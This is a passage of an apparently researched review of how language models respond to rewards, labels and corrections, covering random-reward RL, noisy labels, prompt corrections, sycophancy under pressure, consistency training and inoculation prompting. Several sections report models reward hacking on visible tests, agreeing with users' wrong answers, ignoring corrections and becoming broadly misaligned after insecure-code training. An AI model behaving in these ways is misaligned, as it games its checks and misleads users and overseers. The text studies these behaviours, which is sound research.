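Except where failures were labelled, these studies count a student as successful if it answers correctly despite the flaws in its traces. None of them includes a supervisor who wants the student to adopt a step that looks wrong.

Suppose a bakery decides to add one spare tray to every order, and a supervisor writes traces that include the extra tray. The tray would look like an unnecessary step to a student used to ordinary arithmetic, and unnecessary steps are one of the six kinds of mistake that Misra and colleagues inserted. A student that left out the tray would be right on their test but wrong at the bakery.

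High accuracy after training on corrupted traces can therefore show, at most, that the student adopted few errors. Even that is uncertain for the pretrained students, because researchers tested them on new problems and did not count how often they repeated a particular wrong step from their training data. The section on experiments that could decide between the explanations describes a way to add deliberate corrections to such traces.

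## Students trained with random or wrong rewards

In the previous section, correct rewards repaired students that had copied corrupted traces. Some students also improve when the rewards are wrong or carry no information.

### A coin flip as a control

GRPO, the method that repaired those students, is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program gives each answer a 1 if it matches the answer key and a 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares the student's answers to the same problem, which form a group, by computing an *advantage* for each:

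advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each of the six wrong ones gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely.

If the program instead ignores the answer and sets the reward by coin flip, right and wrong answers have the same expected advantage, zero. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's intention, so any improvement must have another cause.

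In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five rewards, including random and wrong ones, for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. The model initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained student's most common answer | 27.1 |
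| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, using only problems where it was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though the gains took different amounts of time to appear. Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards clearly worked better than the others on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed its score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

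### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues first suggested that the gain was a side effect of clipping, a part of GRPO, and their revised abstract of 2026 makes this the main explanation. Once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its starting value, clipping cancels updates that would push it further away but not updates that would bring it back.

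*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through two cases. A token with a probability of 50% can leave its band at the top (60%) or the bottom (40%), and random rewards pull it back from either side. A token with a probability of 85% can leave only at the bottom, because the top of its band would be 102%, so any net push on it is upwards. Random rewards can therefore make whatever the student already tends to write even more likely.

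In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code. The model can't run the code, so it predicts the output, often correctly. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Without this training, forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

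When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree that clipping explains the gains. They derive a limit on its effect and argue that it gives the student no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the student's output more predictable, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

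### Leaked test problems

The amplified habit could also be recalling memorized answers. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems, so they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.60% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.80%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, and Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the missing text for any problem.

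So Qwen had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems. To test whether this explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by computer, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards made training erratic, and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the student's performance.

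The comparison is imperfect, partly because exact matches were so rare on these problems that the "correct" reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was still all or nothing. The problems were also hard for Qwen, not just new to it, so even a student relying on a useful habit might have had little to amplify. Wu and colleagues calculate that clipping should have almost no effect on the ten-step problems, where the student's typical token probability is about 50%. The result therefore shows that random rewards fail where the student's prior is weak, but not that memory is the only kind of prior that helps.

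Part of the original gain may reflect the prompt format rather than better maths. Qwen's base models score much worse when a prompt uses the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the gain only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claimed gain in reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples.

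### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. A coin flip sometimes rewards a wrong answer or withholds a reward from a right one. A student that is usually right has fewer wrong answers rewarded, so it is more likely to benefit from the training. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. But they also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

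Wu and colleagues had rejected a simpler version of this idea because Qwen, despite its strength in maths, didn't benefit from random rewards on the new arithmetic problems. That result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how often the student is right on the particular problems used, because Qwen almost never got the new problems exactly right.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One was saved at the end of pretraining and the other soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more specialised data. On computer-generated school maths problems, the first was right 2.5% of the time and the second 13.5%. Both were then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so they were rewarded for exactly the same wrong answers. The table shows the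 average gain in points over 16 runs.

| Source of the stored answers | Earlier version's gain | Later version's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets, so something about the student matters too, not just the quality of the answers. The gains also can't all have come from leaked answers, because the problems were newly generated.

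The results behind these averages are very uneven. With the earlier version's answers, one run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run contributed 66.5 of the roughly 72 points the 16 runs gained in total, so the other 15 barely improved on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training with a random reward can therefore still convey some of the supervisor's intention, because the prompt can tell the student which task to do.

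### Noise is not a correction

All three explanations attribute the gains to a habit, memory or general ability the student already had. This supports one part of the prior-driven explanation, that a student can improve without learning the right answers from its supervisor. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by slightly more than 20 points, so a 20-point gain from a weak supervisor's rewards would be poor evidence that the student had learned what the supervisor intended.

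According to the explanation, the student also falls back on its prior when supervision conflicts with it. A coin-flip reward can't test this because it favours no answer, so the student has no supervised answer to adopt or reject. The same student might follow an informative reward closely.

Some evidence suggests that correct rewards can overturn a student's strong preference. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the maths model, used code in 92.2% of its answers, although it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Shao and colleagues found that it largely stopped using code when trained with correct rewards. This wasn't a new ability, since the model could already answer in ordinary language.

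Random and correct rewards changed the student in different ways. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used more and more code, while under correct rewards its use of code rose at first and then fell as its answers in ordinary language improved. Dividing 21.4 by 29.1 therefore doesn't show that about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards came from the prior.

### Wrong labels that were right

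Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly incorrect labels behind the 24.1-point gain were right, including eight in a first sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the key's answer written in a different form. The gain would otherwise seem even stranger than the one from coin flips, because incorrect labels should have pushed the student towards wrong answers.

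Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a second language model check and manual inspection to filter the dataset, and removed 16.4% of it. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of correct labels and verified wrong ones. Compared with training on correct labels only, the student lost:

- 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong
- 3.1 to 7.3 points when 50% were wrong, across five modified versions of GRPO, some of them designed to cope with noise
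- 9.8 points when all of them were wrong

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and no share was small enough to be harmless. On MATH-500, accuracy was 9.0 points lower when all labels were wrong, compared with a 5-point gap between incorrect and correct labels in the original experiment. The false "errors" probably explain part of that difference, though the two studies also used different training software.

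A student trained with every label wrong was still more accurate on its first attempt than before training. It was no more accurate than a student rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had probably learned the format. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Unusually, these wrong labels came from the student itself. They were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common wrong answers, so they usually agreed with its prior, and the student earned rewards more easily from them than from correct labels. Zhu and Kang describe the result as a confirmation bias loop. The uptake rate counts only labels that contradict the prior, so it excludes most of these labels, which are weak evidence of how the student treats a supervisor who disagrees with it.

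Random answer keys are more informative. When Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers with random ones, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the student's accuracy fell by 6.7 to 27.8 points. If the student had kept its prior wherever the rewards conflicted with it, its accuracy would not have changed.

They also studied human mistakes, using a task where models turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, still scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

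None of this explains the gain from coin flips, which don't use an answer key.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, compare 58 studies of faulty rewards and find that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. For random errors, they describe a simple rule based on one number:

J = (chance that a right answer earns the reward) − (chance that a wrong answer does)

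If right answers earn the reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%, J is 0.5, and the student should learn in the right direction about half as fast as it would from perfectly accurate rewards. Rewards assigned by coin flip have a J of 0, so the student should drift without learning. Inverted rewards have a J of −1 and should make the student worse, as they did on the new arithmetic problems.

The rule explains why students can tolerate a lot of random noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached without noise. At 50%, where J is 0, it learned nothing. At 40%, the remaining rewards outweighed the flipped ones, so the student didn't need to identify the flipped rewards or fall back on its prior.

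The rule is only approximate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Slower learning can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic tasks, a student's accuracy fell to 0.6% when a faulty checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% for a student trained with a sound checker. When the fault occurred only half the time, the student didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the pattern increased the reward and how often the student produced it at the start.

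Training reinforces a deliberate correction in the same way as any other rewarded pattern, so the student has to produce the corrected answer before training can reinforce it. Suppose a supervisor rewards "urgent" for messages about the recalled kettle, but the student answers "urgent" only 1% of the time and "routine" otherwise. If the student writes eight answers to each message, about 8 messages in 100 will get at least one "urgent", which training can reinforce. If the student says "urgent" only once in 10,000 answers, fewer than one message in a thousand will. For the rest, all eight answers earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them. The student would keep its old answer and look prior-driven, although it had almost never received a reward for the new one.

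## Corrections given in the prompt

A supervisor can also correct a model without training it by writing the correction in the prompt. Because the prompt states what the supervisor wants, researchers can see directly whether the model acts on it.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

In a well-known puzzle, each pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered the puzzle by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", which keeps the population constant. A model that answered directly got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and used the Fibonacci sequence.

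The new condition works like a deliberate correction. The full test has 80 altered puzzles, many of them now trivial, and 84 altered competition maths problems. To create the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini proposed five new versions of each of 220 originals, o4-mini removed versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest.

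The table shows accuracy (%) on the puzzles. The last two columns count only attempts in which a judge model found that the early reasoning reflected the puzzle's conditions.

| Model | All attempts, no reasoning | All attempts, reasoning | Conditions taken in, no reasoning | Conditions taken in, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
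| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 40.9 | 39.1 |

Qwen3, Claude and Gemini can run with reasoning on or off, so those rows compare the same model in both modes. Reasoning lowered Qwen3's score by about 30 points and Gemini's by almost nothing.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B took in the conditions in 96% of attempts, according to the judge, but answered only 37% correctly. It seems to have registered many corrections and then overridden them. However, an attempt passed the judge's test if any part of the first 15 paragraphs resembled a step in the correct solution, so a model could probably pass by repeating the question.

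Qwen3-32B with reasoning solved 72.8% of the original AIME maths problems but only 29.6% of the altered versions. Some of that drop comes from wrong answer keys rather than old habits. At least two of the six maths problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples have wrong keys. One asks for every *x* that satisfies (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2 and gives the answers as 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong.

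Jang and colleagues measure whether each paragraph of reasoning is closer in wording to the original solution or to the new one, not how often models reverted to the familiar problem. Accuracy held up until about 40% of paragraphs were closer to the original, then fell sharply. This is consistent with models reverting, but the measure would also count a paragraph in which the model considered the original solution and rejected it.

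### Suspected typos

The reasoning models often attributed an odd condition to a typo or a translation mistake. One prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A model took that statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

That is hard to defend, but suspicion can be reasonable. If nine in ten people who post a famous problem with one strange word have mistyped it, a model that always restores the usual wording gives most of them what they want. As with a single contrary label, low uptake doesn't show that a model is insensitive to intentions. A better test is to change the evidence about the intention and see whether uptake changes too.

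Jang and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. Depending on the note's wording, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on altered problems from MATH-500. These figures are imprecise because the two sets contain only 34 and 50 problems. The model seems to have responded somewhat to the clearer statement, but suspicion of typos can't explain most of its failures.

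Cutting the reasoning short after 2,000 tokens helped more, raising accuracy on the altered AIME problems to 51.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on both altered sets when it reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more likely to ignore the alterations.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models repeated chances to accept a correction. When a solver model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with its earlier attempts and all the feedback in view. A filter hid the final answer if the feedback gave it away, so the solver had to use the explanation.

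Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a solver would reach if it acted on all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15–25% below that target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, the science test.

The explanations did help. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

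A classifier model attributed 63% to 100% of Claude's remaining failures, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance". This category covers any failure to use clear and accurate feedback, including when the solver tried to use it and couldn't. In one task, solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16, where 8 × 2 is written 10. No model scored above 20% after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude were nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. A solver can accept that it should use base 16 and still make a mistake in a long calculation. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was also less reliable on this task.

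Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of resistance, because avoiding a rejected option takes no skill. On a four-option question, a solver that crossed off each rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, but models often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had rejected them.

If solvers were falling back on strong priors, they should have resisted most where they were most confident. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words and symbols in the first answer. On multiplication problems, they found no significant correlation between this and accuracy after feedback. They also found:

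- no consistent effect of familiarity, measured by Wikipedia page views for the people and things in a question
- almost no correlation with the number of reasoning steps a problem needed
- little overlap between the questions on which different models got stuck

These results count against a simple prior-driven explanation, though average probability is a crude measure of how strongly a solver favours one answer. Solvers were more accurate when forced to discard answers they had already tried, but a gap remained.

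### Complaints from users

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports a much better response to corrections. The researchers collected 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, leaving out complaints that reflected only that user's taste. A model then revised the answer, once with the complaint and once without it. They also made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by naming the wrong software library, and generated feedback explaining each fix. The table shows the share of issues (%) that each model resolved.

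| Model | Real complaints, without feedback | Real complaints, with feedback | Planted mistakes, without feedback | Planted mistakes, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 42.7 | 77.9 |

The 89% overstates the effect of feedback, since Gemini resolved 70% of the issues without it. A better measure of how well a model uses feedback is its success on the issues it couldn't resolve alone. Gemini resolved 215 of about 300 such issues when it saw the complaint, or about 72%. Qwen3-8B resolved 274 of about 740, or 37%.

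These models revised answers from existing conversations, so unlike the solvers in Jiang and colleagues' study, they didn't have to give up an answer of their own. The figures for real complaints also depend on a judge model that agreed only weakly with human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with them was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted mistakes.

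Another judge chose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the 215 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. An experimenter who relied on such a judge could miss many corrections that the model had accepted.

### Examples with flipped labels

A supervisor can also correct a model by example. In flipped-label experiments, the prompt contains several film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, followed by a new review for the model to label. A model that follows the pattern in the examples will label a favorable review "negative".

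Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels, while smaller models could not, according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025). Larger models probably know the labels' usual meanings better, so greater knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model harder to redirect.

Krishna Kumar tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't override the usual meanings, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model.

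The share of answers that match the flipped labels is more informative. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified over 90% of film reviews correctly. With eight flipped examples, it gave the flipped label for about 52% of them. One flipped example lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect grew with the number of examples. However, a model guessing at random would also give the flipped label half the time.

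The intention in these prompts is also unclear. They begin with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, so a model that calls a good review positive follows the written instruction but not the examples.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) adds evidence that small models can adopt flipped labels. All the models it tested, including some with just over a billion parameters, improved at flipped-label tasks that depend on understanding context.

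### A stated rule beside a familiar name

Even when the supervisor states the rule, the surrounding text can matter more than the rule. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) studied small models that choose between options instead of writing text in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*. Each option has a short name and a definition in which developers state the rule they want.

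In one test, the models sort customer support tickets into "escalate" and "hold". The definition of "escalate" might be that the customer is on the Enterprise plan and wants a refund. Only the definitions contain the rule, and guessing would score 50%.

A model called LAYA-TD scored 74.2% with these names and 89.3% when Azizi and colleagues renamed the options A and B. Telling the model to ignore the names and use the definitions added only 1.4 points. Deleting the names from its input, without changing its weights, raised its score to 89.1%. The model could evidently apply the rule, but a familiar name beside the rule interfered. The same renaming raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, from 78.9% to 90.9%.

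The interference was much worse on standard tasks such as classifying sentiment. When each class kept its correct definition but had another class's name, LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 13.6%. Those instructions are contradictory, so a model that follows the name isn't clearly ignoring the developer's intention. The comparison with A and B avoids this problem. None of the models Azizi and colleagues tested had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

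### Wrong suggestions

A prompt can contain errors as well as corrections. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models on 700 four-option questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it with eight messages in random order. Two messages named a wrong answer, one as the user's opinion and one as though the model had already agreed to it. The others included "Are you sure?", appeals to expertise and insults.

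The table covers five of the models. The last column counts failures in which, according to Li and colleagues, the model adopted the wrong answer the user had given as an opinion.

| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned at least once | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) | 28 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 (20%) | 9 |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 (14%) | 44 |
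| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) | 3 |

Many models later returned to the right answer. Suggested wrong answers caused 155 of the 1,347 failures Li and colleagues counted, about the share expected if all eight kinds of message worked equally well, although they describe these suggestions as effective against every model. Grok-4.1 was the exception, with suggested answers causing 44 of its 101 failures. Most of the other failures followed messages that gave no reason to prefer a different answer, so in those cases the models can't have been weighing new evidence about the question.

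None of these studies gave a model both good and bad corrections, so none of them alone can show whether a model distinguishes between the two. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in two of the studies. It solved 50.6% of the altered puzzles in one, and in the other it abandoned 40% of its correct answers at least once under pressure, so it doesn't always resist corrections or always accept them. The difference between these figures isn't its intent contrast, however, because the puzzles stated a condition once, while the quiz questions came with eight rounds of pressure. The model's priors may also have been much stronger on one set than on the other.

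### From prompts to training

Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training as well, but they tested only prompts. No experiment in this section tested the same correction both in a prompt and in training, and there are reasons to expect the results to differ.

A model can reinterpret a correction in its prompt or dismiss it as a typo. Fine-tuning leaves less room for this because each update makes the supervised answer more likely, even if the model would have taken that answer for a mistake. Enough updates may change an answer that no prompt would have changed. Krishna Kumar recommends fine-tuning, among other methods, when a developer needs labels to have unusual meanings.

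Training can also make a model less responsive to prompts. Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five models trained from it by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B solved 51.5% of the altered AIME problems, and all five trained models solved fewer, though some only slightly. A model could therefore learn what is rewarded in training and become harder to correct afterwards.

Conversely, a model can follow a correction in a prompt but learn little from it in training. Suppose a company writes in a prompt, "We have recalled this kettle, so mark every message about it as urgent." The model can apply that rule at once to messages it has never seen. If it is instead trained on three kettle messages labeled "urgent", without the recall notice, it may learn nothing or learn only those three messages. Three thousand labels would probably teach it to mark kettle messages as urgent, but it could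 learn this without inferring the recall. It might then keep marking them as urgent after the company had replaced every kettle.

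## Training meant to change what the model already does

Suppose the company has replaced every recalled kettle and wants its model to stop marking messages about them as urgent. The company is now trying to change the model's prior, so the model would fail by falling back on it, even though doing so helped students in most of the experiments so far.

### Models with a known fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open models one of four faults by fine-tuning them on unsuitable examples, then checked whether a further round of training made the fault rarer. The faults were:

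- *reward hacking*: the model gets a high score by cheating, for example by writing code that works only on the visible tests
- *emergent misalignment*: after training on one narrow kind of bad answer, here risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated topics
- *spurious correlation*: the model rates a restaurant review as more positive if it mentions the ambiance
- *sycophancy*: the model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem

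The further round was *consistency training*, in which a model is trained to give the same answer across several attempts at a question or several versions of it. Developers can use it without correct labels. Like Burns and colleagues' confidence term, it rewards the student for answers the student already gives.

Africa and Mani tested seven methods. In five of them, the faulty model wrote labels for new questions and then trained on those labels:

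- *most confident*: write three answers and keep the one with the highest average probability
- *varied sampling*: write three answers with different sampling procedures and let a small ranking model choose
- *matching formats*: keep an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning
- *revision*: write a draft, then an improved version
- *self-scoring*: write an answer and put the model's own score for it in front

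The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a cue that brings out the fault and one without. They train the model to produce the same output, or the same internal activations, with the cue as without it.

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
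|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate before consistency training (%)* | *76.1* | *18.0* | *40.3* | *77.6* |
| Most confident | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Varied sampling | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Matching formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Revision | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-scoring | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Paired prompts, output | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Paired prompts, activations | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

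Reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs, and emergent misalignment also mostly became rarer. Sycophancy mostly became more common, falling in only 43 of 174 runs. Results varied a lot between runs.

The biggest drops may be misleading. After training with paired prompts, the models averaged 26% to 28% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat on them. (The paper's breakdown of these scores by model doesn't match its breakdown by method, so the figures are rough.)

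The effect of the paired-prompt methods also depends on what the model does without the cue. Irpan and colleagues had earlier used them to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually answered honestly when there was no cue. Africa and Mani started with models that were often sycophantic even without the cue, and the methods reinforced that sycophancy.

### Why some faults faded

Surprisingly, training a model on its own answers can remove a fault, possibly because the methods select better answers. Suppose half of a model's answers contain the fault, and a method draws three answers and keeps the highest-scoring one as a training label. If faulty answers always score higher, the method keeps a clean one only when all three are clean, so the share of faulty labels rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If faulty answers always score lower, the share falls to 12.5%. If the score is unrelated to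 the fault, the share stays at 50%.

Africa and Mani prove a general version of this, but their proof doesn't explain most of their results. High-scoring and low-scoring answers usually differed by less than 10 points in their rate of faults, so selection should have had little effect. In tests on reward hacking, the methods also worked about as well with only one answer to choose from. Self-scoring worked best with one answer and had no effect with eight.

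They conclude that most of the change came from training on text that was generally different from the model's usual output. As a check, they trained models on a single, most likely answer to each question, with no scoring or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7). Four of the five label-writing methods raised sycophancy by 4 to 8 points, so choosing or revising answers may have made it worse. But only one of the direct comparisons with the training that skipped these steps was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042).

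Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a coherent habit: a model can agree with the user in the same way on every question, whereas a hack has to fit a particular test. When an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model labelled the same prompts, their labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This difference between two models is only indirect evidence that hacking is unstable within one model. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the label-writing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Larger models may hack more coherently, but Africa and Mani used only one random seed at this size.

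None of these students received labels showing what the supervisor wanted, so they were not accepting a correction when their faults faded. The faults were recent, and as they faded, the students may have returned to older habits from earlier training. The results for sycophancy fit this view. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the version already trained to be a helpful assistant.

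### Better results from a smaller labeller

Africa and Mani also replaced some of the labels with answers from other models. The student was a Llama-3.1-8B with the reward-hacking fault. The table shows the change in reward hacking (%), averaged over the five label-writing methods.

| Share of labels replaced | Labels from an 8B model | Labels from a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5 | −24.9 |
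| 25% | −27.8 | −11.7 |
| 50% | −39.0 | −2.4 |

Labels from the smaller model helped, and labels from the larger one nearly cancelled the benefit. These are presumably relative changes, because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.78%, which can't fall by 39 points. With no labels replaced, the two columns describe the same training, so the difference between them roughly indicates the noise.

The 8B labeller was the same size as the student, so this isn't a case of a weak supervisor outperforming a strong one in the usual sense. The labeller was the original Llama model without the added fault (the instruction-tuned version according to the main text, the base version according to the appendix). Its labels probably resembled what the student would have written before it learned to hack.

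Africa and Mani suggest that the smaller model's labels were more varied, or closer to the student's own way of writing. The second explanation fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that students learn more from solutions in familiar wording. If neither labeller's answers contained hacks, both sets expressed the same correction, and the student learned it more readily from the set that was closer to its own writing before this training. The student's prior would then affect which corrections it learns as well as which errors it ignores.

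### Insecure code for a lesson

Other experiments keep the training answers nearly the same and change the reason given for them. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when models trained to write insecure code without explanation became broadly misaligned, including being more likely to promote anti-human views. The effect was much weaker when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code for teaching.

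The code was nearly the same in both datasets, so the request around it must explain most of the difference. An assistant that gives insecure code to someone who hasn't asked for it appears malicious or careless, while one that supplies it for a lesson is being helpful. A student that learned from the apparent intention would generalize differently depending on which dataset it was trained on, as these models did.

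### Asking for the fault during training

Two teams tested this idea more widely in 2025 and agreed to call it *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, trains on the unchanged answers, and leaves the request out when using the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts instead included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

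This comes closer to measuring an intent contrast than anything else in this report. Both runs used the same answers, and the student doesn't normally reply to English messages in Spanish or in capitals. Which habit it kept depended on the added sentence, so a fixed prior against Spanish or capitals can't explain the result.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it for three datasets, while the students still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One dataset contained only examples of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the student infers bad intent from such data and that the instruction accounts for that intent.

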